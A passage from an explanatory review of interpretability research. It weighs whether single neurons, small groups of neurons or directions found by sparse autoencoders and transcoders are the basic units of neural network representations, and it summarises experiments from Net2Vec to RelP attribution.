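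The best group size depends on the model as well as the concept. Neurons for programming languages and for facts about people became more specialised as models grew, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little. Other properties needed more neurons in larger models. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code, and shouting.

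### Combinations of channels in image networks

Image classifiers had already provided similar evidence on a larger range of concepts. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the best single channel for a concept with a weighted combination of all the channels in a layer of AlexNet. It used over 60,000 images in which people had labelled colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. The classification test was to decide whether an image contained the concept, and the segmentation test, which covered 682 concepts, was to mark the pixels that belonged to it.

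For segmentation, they turned each channel into an on–off signal and took a weighted sum of the signals. This combines the two kinds of group, because each channel must pass its own threshold before it contributes to the sum. For classification, they used the channels' average activations directly, so the result was an ordinary direction.

Combinations did at least as well as the best single channel for most concepts:

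| Test | First layer | Third layer | Fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 91.6% | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| Classification | 87.8% | 85.0% | 88.1% |

The comparison favours combinations in one respect, because a single channel is a special case of a weighted combination. With enough data, the combination should never do worse. But Fong and Vedaldi tested both on images they had not used for fitting, where the combination's extra flexibility can hurt its performance. Of the 133 concepts that combinations classified worse than single channels did in the fifth layer, 103 had at most 20 training images.

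The number of channels needed is more informative than the fact that groups outperformed single channels. In the fifth layer, segmentation worked best with about 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification improved up to about 50 channels for most kinds of concept, but only up to about 15 for scenes. A later comparison of methods, *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), kept the 16-channel version as a baseline. The results for objects support small groups, but the 128 channels used for colours are half of the layer's 256, which is closer to a dense direction than to a small group.

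Fong and Vedaldi also found that a single channel could be useful for several concepts. About 15% of the channels in the first layer were the best single choice for 20 or more concepts. One channel in the fifth layer was active on the torsos of sheep, cows and horses, though many people would describe that as one concept. The best single channels also looked better in the images that activated them most strongly than in ordinary use. For many images that contained a dog or a train, the best channel marked none of the right pixels, often because its activation never passed the threshold. The combination of channels gave sensible results for a much wider range of images.

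### Removing selective neurons

Two studies from 2018 used ablation to find out whether networks rely on selective neurons, and they seemed to give opposite answers.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mostly to one class of image matter more than others. They measured class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

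Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. The result is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

They then ablated neurons one at a time in three networks. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons did less damage on average. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no clear relationship. Removing selective neurons from a larger network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, did no extra damage either.

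Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. Removing neurons reduced accuracy less in the five networks that did best on new images than in the five that did worst, so the networks that generalised well depended less on any single neuron. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective neurons might be misleading.

But they acknowledged that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A neuron that detects wheels could be useful for recognising cars, lorries and bicycles, so it would have low class selectivity despite having one clear meaning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether neurons with one meaning are important.

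Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that average accuracy had hidden the effect of removing single neurons. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, one neuron in the fifth layer responded to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

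The largest loss among 365 classes will seem high partly because it was picked from so many. To make the comparison fairer, Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the same layer and recorded the largest loss for each. Ablating neurons did more damage to particular classes than ablating random directions, even though the largest loss was picked from 365 classes in both cases.

They then removed neurons in groups. For each class, they repeatedly removed whichever neuron would reduce accuracy on that class the most. Removing five neurons this way reduced accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. After 10 to 15 targeted removals, accuracy on some classes was very low.

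This is causal evidence that the network relies on small groups of neurons to recognise a class. It doesn't show that each group represents one concept, because the neurons for "bedroom" might separately detect beds, lamps and curtains. Single neurons also mattered on their own, so the experiment supports the view that neurons are the basic units too.

Zhou and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, spread information about each class more evenly over the layer and reduced the damage from removing any one neuron. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) objects that both studies removed neurons from trained networks, which shows whether a network uses a neuron but not whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing selective neurons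 did more damage early in training than later, so a neuron's importance can also depend on when researchers test it.

### A geometric account of joint firing

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why a concept might need several units even if each one works exactly as intended. The paper treats a concept as a set of points in activation space. Its units are the latents of sparse autoencoders rather than neurons of the original network, but a ReLU latent, like a ReLU neuron, divides its input space with one flat boundary and is active on only one side.

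One latent can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary fits between them, which is impossible when other concepts surround it on all sides. In two dimensions, the boundaries of three latents can form a triangle around the concept. Each latent would be active for the concept and many of its neighbours, so each would look polysemantic, but all three would be active together only inside the triangle.

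Zhang and colleagues proved that a finite group of ReLU latents can separate a concept exactly if and only if no point outside the concept lies in, or arbitrarily close to, its convex hull. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains the concept and every straight line between two of the region's points. A ring-shaped concept with other points in the middle fails this test, so no number of jointly active latents can isolate it.

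In a test of the theory on artificial data with a surrounded concept, F1 rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven. In an autoencoder trained on the internal representations of an image model, five latents together raised F1 for photographs of tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. On sentences from one-star restaurant and business reviews, three latents raised F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590.

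More latents did not always help. Each additional latent removes some false alarms but can also exclude real examples of the concept, as in the five-neuron example when the threshold was five. With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of 15 concepts had their best score with several latents. But when the comparison included Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the most active latents for each input, 12 of the 15 had their best score with a single Top-K latent. A Top-K latent's activity depends on how strongly other latents respond, so its boundary can be more complicated than that of a ReLU latent. The number of units a concept needs therefore depends partly on the type of unit, as well as on the concept.

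Combining latents also produces many candidate groups, since 1,000 latents form 500,500 sets of one or two. In autoencoders trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found that a simple rule was a good fit for about 31% of the overlaps between pairs of latents. The overlap between forms of "add" and verbs about sorting contained words such as "add", "insert" and "delete". Other pairs had no apparent shared meaning, even though they were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

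### Who chooses the group?

Individual neurons are already parts of the network, but an analyst usually has to choose which neurons belong to a group. Gurnee and colleagues chose the concept, the layer, the examples and the maximum number of neurons before their algorithm selected a group. With different counterexamples for "social security", the algorithm might select different neurons.

The number of possible groups makes this worse. Suppose each group of three neurons from a layer of 3,000 gave a random yes or no answer to every input. On a test with 20 examples, we would expect about 4,300 of the 4.5 billion groups to get every answer right by chance. They would fail on new examples, so testing on separate data removes most of the problem, as it did for Fong and Vedaldi's concepts with few training images. But separate data doesn't help when both datasets contain the same accidental pattern,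 such as a phrase that appears only in legal documents.

Different groups of neurons can also predict a concept equally well. If five neurons carry the same information, a probe limited to two neurons would do equally well with any pair of them, and it would leave out the other three even if the network relied on them. The smallest group that predicts a concept is therefore not necessarily the group that represents it.

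The other objection, which applies to any probe, is that a group may contain information the network never uses, as the experiments on BERT and parts of speech showed for whole layers. The evidence from compound words faces this objection, because the probes and the sums of activations show that three neurons can identify "social security", but not that any later layer combines them.

We can test whether the three neurons work as a group by examining their output weights. If the weights share a component that helps to predict words about pensions, the neurons' signals for "social security" add up, while their other meanings contribute to different predictions. Ablating all three should then impair the prediction of pension words much more than ablating three other neurons that respond to the phrase but lack the shared component.

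## The case for directions in activation space

Researchers who take directions as the basic units drop the limit on the number of neurons in a group. In their view each feature has its own direction, usually with weights on many of the layer's neurons, and a layer represents far more features than it has neurons. The activation of neuron n is then a sum of contributions from all the features present:

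aₙ = bₙ + f₁d₁ₙ + f₂d₂ₙ + …

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢₙ is the weight of its direction on neuron n, and bₙ is a constant. If the directions for academic citations and for Korean text both have a weight of 0.3 on a neuron, either feature at strength 5 raises the neuron's activation by 1.5. On this view, the neuron has no meaning of its own and only appears to have two because two directions overlap on it.

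### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. The phrase became common after Elhage and colleagues' work on toy models. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and don't test it.

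Lee and colleagues distinguish the strong claim that all features are directions from the weak claim that some are. One feature with another shape is enough to refute the strong claim, and researchers have already found some. For example, certain language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim is almost impossible to refute, because failing to find a direction for one feature doesn't show that other features lack one.

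Kiho Park and colleagues split the hypothesis differently, using pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They ask whether the differences between all such pairs lie along a shared direction, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector to the activations can change the concept. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* states the last condition formally as a requirement that moving the activations along the concept's direction must raise the probability that the concept is present. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

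None of these versions alone favours directions over neurons, because every neuron is a direction. A layer with one feature per neuron would satisfy even the strong version. The case for directions also requires that most features don't line up with individual neurons. Word vectors, probes and steering mainly support linearity, while most of the evidence on whether features line up with neurons comes from sparse autoencoders.

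### Word vectors, probes and steering

The "king" and "queen" example comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013), which found that a constant offset between word vectors characterised each relationship. Later work tested this with analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", taking the word whose vector is closest to b − a + c as the answer. The GloVe word vectors reportedly gave the right answer for 75% of one set of analogies, but for less than 30% of a larger set with more kinds of relationship. At least in those vectors, then, some relationships between words are linear and many are not.

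Linear probes have found directions for many properties in language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that recover the locations of places and the dates of events, and a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones across topics.

Linear probes of a small network trained on records of the board game Othello succeeded or failed depending on how researchers defined the feature. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these reached 99% accuracy in the fourth layer. The players alternate turns, so a direction for "mine" matches black on half of the turns and white on the other half. The result is strong evidence of linearity,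 but if researchers can redefine the feature whenever a probe fails, no failed probe can count against the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the model, layer, feature definition and dataset for every claim.

Steering shows that some of these directions affect the output. Adding a direction for positive sentiment to the activations makes a model's text more positive, and the effect is usually largest in the middle layers.

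There is also a theoretical argument. A language model gives the next token y a probability proportional to exp(h · γ(y)), where h is the final residual stream and γ(y) is the list of output weights for y. The probabilities of "queen" and "king" then satisfy

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a reading along a direction, so the final residual stream has to represent this ratio linearly. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, in a simplified model of language, that learning these probabilities also gives underlying concepts their own directions. Lee and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only the last layer before the output. The dispute about neurons is mostly about earlier layers, where the argument makes linear features plausible but doesn't guarantee them.

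### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train a probe, a researcher must already know which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without being given any concepts. Researchers run a large amount of text through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activation vector x of one layer at each token. The autoencoder then processes each vector in two steps. Its encoder computes an activation for every latent:

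fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Its decoder uses these activations to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The list eᵢ determines when latent i is active, and dᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The constants b and cᵢ are also learned. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, with λ setting the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by making fᵢ smaller and dᵢ longer by the same factor.

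Suppose x has two coordinates and there are three latents, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. The encoder uses the same directions and all the constants are zero. For the vector (−1, 1.73), the three weighted sums are −1, 2 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder multiplies the second direction by 2, which recovers (−1, 1.73).

The reconstruction error alone would not be enough to determine this answer. The three directions add up to zero, so activations of 1, 3 and 1 rebuild the vector equally well. But those activations add up to 5 instead of 2, so their sparsity penalty is higher. When there are more latents than dimensions, a vector can be rebuilt in many ways, and the penalty favours those that use few latents.

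The penalty makes activations smaller than the features' true strengths. For a single latent of length 1 whose true strength is a, the activation f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature at strength 2 gets an activation of 1.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 gets an activation of 0.

More powerful algorithms could find sparse reconstructions that this simple encoder misses. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred the simple encoder partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. Each latent computes a weighted sum and a ReLU, which is about as much as a neuron in the network can compute.

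### Interpreting a latent

Training produces directions without labels. Researchers interpret them with the same methods as neurons, including ablation and steering.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. One latent was active mainly on apostrophes and more weakly on other punctuation. Removing it mostly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, which often follows an apostrophe, as in "let's". Separate latents responded to the apostrophes in "don't" and "they'll".

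They also scored 150 latents with the method that Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2's neurons. The latents scored higher than random directions, the coordinates of the residual stream, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer. The scores also weren't high in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

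This comparison provides little evidence about neurons, because the coordinates of the residual stream have almost no special status. A second experiment better tests whether the network uses the latents. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" with the name of the other person in the story. Cunningham and colleagues changed the name in the story, recorded the latents' activations, and copied some of them into the model's run on the original sentence. They had to copy fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the changed story.

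### 512 neurons and more than 4,000 latents

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared latents with neurons. They trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens. One of the 512 neurons in its MLP responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text.

The team had first tried to build language models with monosemantic neurons and had given up. They explain why with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for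 a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron that responds to two features has the lower loss, even though there is no superposition. However, a neuron for two similar features would do equally well, so the argument explains why neurons respond to more than one feature but not why they combine unrelated ones, such as dialogue and Korean.

The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors. They studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. In a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of its latents were never active and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million, which left 3,636 for the main analysis.

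One of the latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at a high value while the model continued a list of numbers made the model produce Arabic text. No single neuron responded to Arabic in the same way. The researchers found only one neuron with any Arabic text among the 20 inputs that activated it most, and it had a single Arabic example. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mixture of languages other than English. The latent's direction had weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude were negative.

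This latent was a favourable case, because a program can easily identify Arabic characters. To judge typical latents, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated 412 samples from 162 randomly selected latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples came from the whole range of each unit's activations, not only the strongest. Anthropic's model Claude also wrote explanations and used them to predict which next tokens each unit makes more likely.

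| Test | Latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median rating by the blind rater (above 8 means fairly interpretable) | 12 | 0 |
| Claude's accuracy on tokens made more likely (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |

A rating of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about what the unit represented. The difference between the ratings of latents and neurons is too large to dismiss, but Jermyn was the only human rater and an author of the study. The latents also matched their interpretations less well at low activations. The autoencoder had eight times as many latents as there were neurons, and dividing the same activity among more units should make each one narrower, and so easier to describe, even if the network doesn't use them as separate units.

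The latents also captured most of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, or 94.5% with a much larger autoencoder. But the model has only one layer, so each latent affects the output almost linearly. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this makes linear features more likely to appear in this model than in deeper ones.

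Autoencoders with more latents also divided the text more finely. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, separate latents responded to letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. In a larger autoencoder, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that smaller dictionaries summarise a fixed set of finer features. If so, a direction from any one dictionary may combine several basic units.

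### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is far simpler than any that people use in practice. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

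The best-known latent was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on attempts to divide by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers held the latent at a high value, the model reported an error in correct code. When they held it at a large negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the mistake. When they raised a latent for addition, the model treated a function that multiplies as one that adds, and answered 3 for the inputs 1 and 2.

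These experiments show that the directions influence the output in ways that match their labels. They are weaker evidence about what happens during ordinary use, because a ReLU latent can never have a negative activation and no text in the sample raised the bridge latent anywhere near ten times its maximum.

Templeton and colleagues then tested whether the autoencoder had merely rediscovered neurons. They calculated the correlation between a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary and every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons by having Claude 3 Opus explain each unit and then predict its activations on new text. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average. They were also more specific, meaning that the text that activated them fitted their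 descriptions better.

The low correlations are good evidence that most latents are not copies of single neurons, but they don't rule out small groups of neurons. If a latent were the plain sum of n independent neurons with equal variance, its correlation with each would be 1/√n, or 0.29 for 12 neurons. A correlation of 0.3 or less could therefore come from a direction that involves a dozen neurons or one that involves thousands.

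The list of latents was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Whether a concept had its own latent depended on how often it appeared in text. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion active latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

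### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation. It takes the input h of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output through many sparse latents:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

ŷ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The loss is ‖MLP(h) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The equations are almost the same as the autoencoder's, except that the target is the output of the MLP layer instead of the input vector.

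Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method because tracing circuits through an MLP layer is difficult with autoencoders. A latent before the layer may affect a latent after it through thousands of neurons, and how it does so changes with the input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of latent i in one layer to latent j in a later one is

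zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ, the activation of latent i, depends on the input. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5 and zᵢ is 3, latent i adds 1.5 to the weighted sum of latent j. The multiplier dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every input, so researchers can learn part of a latent's behaviour from the weights alone. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the word pieces with the largest multipliers included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects eastern European surnames.

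Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder in Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents to be interpretable, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, takes the input of one MLP layer and predicts its contribution to the outputs of that layer and every layer after it. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with such transcoders and graphs how latents affect one another on a particular prompt. The replacement is inexact, but a "local" version adds the errors back so that the MLP outputs match the original exactly, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains.

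A transcoder can reproduce a network's output correctly and still misrepresent the steps that led to it. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* reports an experiment on a small network with known circuits, in which the transcoder turned computations with several steps into sums of single steps. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The connections in a graph built from a transcoder may therefore exist in the transcoder but not in the network.

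### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied these methods to other kinds of model. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses transcoders on a model of biological cells, and *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts them to an image-generating model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each on the Qwen-3 family of language models, and sets latents to zero to check what they represent.

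Some newer work uses latents as practical tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent looks for hidden behaviour in other models. One version of the agent receives the most active latents from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, after another model removes those that concern only syntax or don't fit together. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses latents as fixed coordinates for comparing models. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them in place of neurons to identify AI-written text. *Position* (2025) recommends autoencoders for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for.

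Some latents are more useful than others for changing behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reported that a latent's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will work. A latent can be a useful label for a pattern in the data without being a basic unit of the network, so these applications support the method more than the hypothesis behind it.

### Why a direction might be more basic than a neuron

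The holders' most direct answer is that later layers never receive a neuron's activation by itself. Each neuron's output weights uₙ mix its activation into the residual stream, so the whole layer contributes the following to the weighted sum of a later neuron with input weights w:

a₁(u₁ · w) + a₂(u₂ · w) + …

A later neuron's input from an earlier layer is a reading along a direction in that layer's activation space. The weight on each earlier neuron n is uₙ · w, where uₙ is neuron n's output weight vector and w is the later neuron's input weight vector. The direction follows one neuron's axis only if uₙ · w is zero for all the other neurons, and nothing in the architecture requires that. A single earlier neuron is therefore one of many possible directions the later neuron could read. This argument applies only to how the network uses activations, because the nonlinear function that produces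 them still acts on each neuron separately.

Superposition gives a second reason to treat directions as the basic units. Bricken and colleagues describe a small network as a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser one, in which each feature would have its own neuron. In this account, the neurons of the simulated network share the real neurons, and each corresponds to a direction in the real network's activation space. This fits Elhage and colleagues' definition of a feature as something that a large enough network would give its own neuron. The argument depends on superposition being the correct explanation of polysemantic neurons, which Cammarata disputes.

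Proponents of directions also point out that their method could have identified individual neurons as features. An autoencoder can learn a direction with all its weight on one neuron, and Bricken and colleagues accept that some features may be like that. Most of the latents that they and Templeton's team examined were not aligned with a single neuron.

Finally, similar latents appeared in two separately trained transformers, which we might not expect if directions were only a product of the analysis. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different random starting weights and matched each latent with the most similar one in the new model. The median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched in the same way. Some of that gap could be because each latent had 4,096 candidates for a match and each neuron had only 512. Bricken and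 colleagues took the result as a sign that features exist beyond individual models, but they remained agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description made afterwards.

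## The case for the single neuron

Researchers who favour neurons object that a sparse autoencoder's latents belong to a second network, trained to imitate part of the first. Cammarata wants to study a network's own neurons and circuits directly and test explanations of them by experiment. He thinks researchers turned to learned decompositions only because polysemantic neurons made networks look tangled.

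### A complete list of parts

Apart from a constant, the contributions of an MLP layer's neurons add up to the layer's exact output, with nothing left over.

Proponents of directions are right that a later neuron receives a weighted sum over the whole layer. But the nonlinear step happens in one neuron at a time. In a gated MLP, for example, a neuron has two lists of input weights, g and v, and its activation is

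a = SiLU(g · h) × (v · h)

Here h is the residual stream and SiLU is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. No other neuron in the layer affects a. Any computation in the layer beyond weighted sums of its input therefore happens inside individual neurons.

A sparse autoencoder only approximates a layer's activations. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance. A circuit built from latents needs an error term for the rest, and if a behaviour depends on that term, the latents can't fully explain it. Arora and colleagues add that using learned dictionaries to follow a model through training takes extra computation, whereas its neurons are available at every stage.

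Completeness alone doesn't make neurons the basic units. The coordinates of the residual stream also add up to the whole stream, but hardly any of them mean anything individually. A complete list of parts helps only if people can understand the parts and each behaviour depends on fairly few of them.

### Clean units in earlier networks

In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues developed Network Dissection to count the channels of an image classifier that match concepts people can name. They used a large set of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each object, part, material, texture, colour and scene. For each channel they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions. They then scored the channel against each concept by dividing the overlap between the area above the threshold and the area of the concept by the total area covered by either.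 A channel counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04.

They then rotated the activations of one of AlexNet's layers at random and repeated the count, and the number of concepts with a detector fell sharply. The rotation could not change the network's accuracy, since a later layer can undo it exactly. The researchers concluded that a network doesn't need interpretable units to classify well, but that training had nonetheless aligned concepts with the channels. Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference when they compared neurons with random directions by eye.

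But the threshold of 0.04 is low. If a channel and a concept each cover 100 pixels and share only eight of them, the score is 8/192, or 0.042, which passes. The method also records the best match for each channel and doesn't penalise responses to other things, so a polysemantic channel can count as a detector. The experiment is good evidence that the neuron axes are special, but weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning.

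Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found a more striking example in the same year. They trained a recurrent network, an older type of language model, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the review was positive or negative. A threshold on that single unit classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. But sentiment was an unusually favourable case because it affects the wording throughout a review, and finding one unit with a clear meaning is little evidence about the other 4,095.

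In 2021 Gabriel Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that processes both pictures and text. One of its neurons responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. It resembles the neurons in epilepsy patients that responded to both a celebrity's face and written name. As with those neurons, people could disagree about whether it represents a single concept, since it responds to both an animal and a superhero. Cammarata now traces his idea of recursive generalisation to a subsection of that study.

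### Why outputs make neurons look bad

These examples didn't show that neurons were good units for explaining a whole behaviour. Earlier comparisons suggested they weren't, because circuits built from autoencoder latents were much smaller than circuits built from neurons. But the "neurons" in those comparisons were the coordinates of MLP outputs, and Arora and colleagues tested how much difference it makes to use MLP activations instead.

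A circuit made of MLP output coordinates can need thousands of components to carry a signal that comes from one neuron. Llama 3.1 8B, the model they studied, has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer and 4,096 coordinates in the residual stream. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and an output weight of 1/64 on every coordinate. A later neuron whose input weights are also all 1/64 receives a signal of 3 from it, and each coordinate contributes 3/4,096. To preserve 90% of that signal, a circuit needs about 3,690 output coordinates but only one neuron activation.

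In a real layer, many neurons are active and their output weights are uneven, so the gap is smaller. In Arora and colleagues' tests, circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs. They attribute this to the activations having a privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

It is still common to treat the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, does this by default, and users who want the actual hidden units have to select them. The default takes less compute and lets users treat MLP and attention layers alike. Results for "neurons" in two studies can therefore refer to different units.

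### How RelP scores a neuron

To build a circuit, researchers need a score for how much each neuron contributes to the behaviour. The most direct method is to change one neuron at a time and rerun the model, but Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and therefore almost 459,000 neurons, each with a separate activation at every token. Attribution methods estimate all the effects together. In the agreement tests, each score has the form

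score = (a − a′) × slope

where a is the neuron's activation on a sentence, a′ is its activation on a contrasting sentence, and the slope is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the slope for every neuron.

A slope at one point can be misleading when the function is curved. Integrated gradients, an older method, averages the slopes at several points between a′ and a, but it is slower and often noisy in deep networks.

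Jafari and colleagues developed a different solution, RelP (relevance patching), in 2025, and Arora and colleagues arrived at it at about the same time. RelP replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the sentence being studied. For example, SiLU(x) equals x × s(x), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a number between 0 and 1. RelP treats s(x) as a constant and uses it as the slope.

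| x | SiLU(x) | x times the true slope | x times RelP's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.27 |

The true slope measures the effect of a tiny further change in x, so it gives the wrong total in both rows. RelP's slope gives the exact value.

RelP also treats the attention pattern and the number the normalisation step divides by as constants. It needs another rule for gated neurons, because each one multiplies two weighted sums. If the factors are 2 and 3, the ordinary calculation credits each with the full product of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6, which keeps the total score the same from one layer to the next.

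RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. But RelP holds the attention pattern constant, so its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing which words an attention head attends to. To guard against errors in the scores, Arora and colleagues tested every circuit on the original model.

### Agreement between subject and verb

Their main test was subject–verb agreement, for which other researchers had already built circuits from latents. The model reads the beginning of a sentence and has to prefer the correct verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the correct verb is "have".

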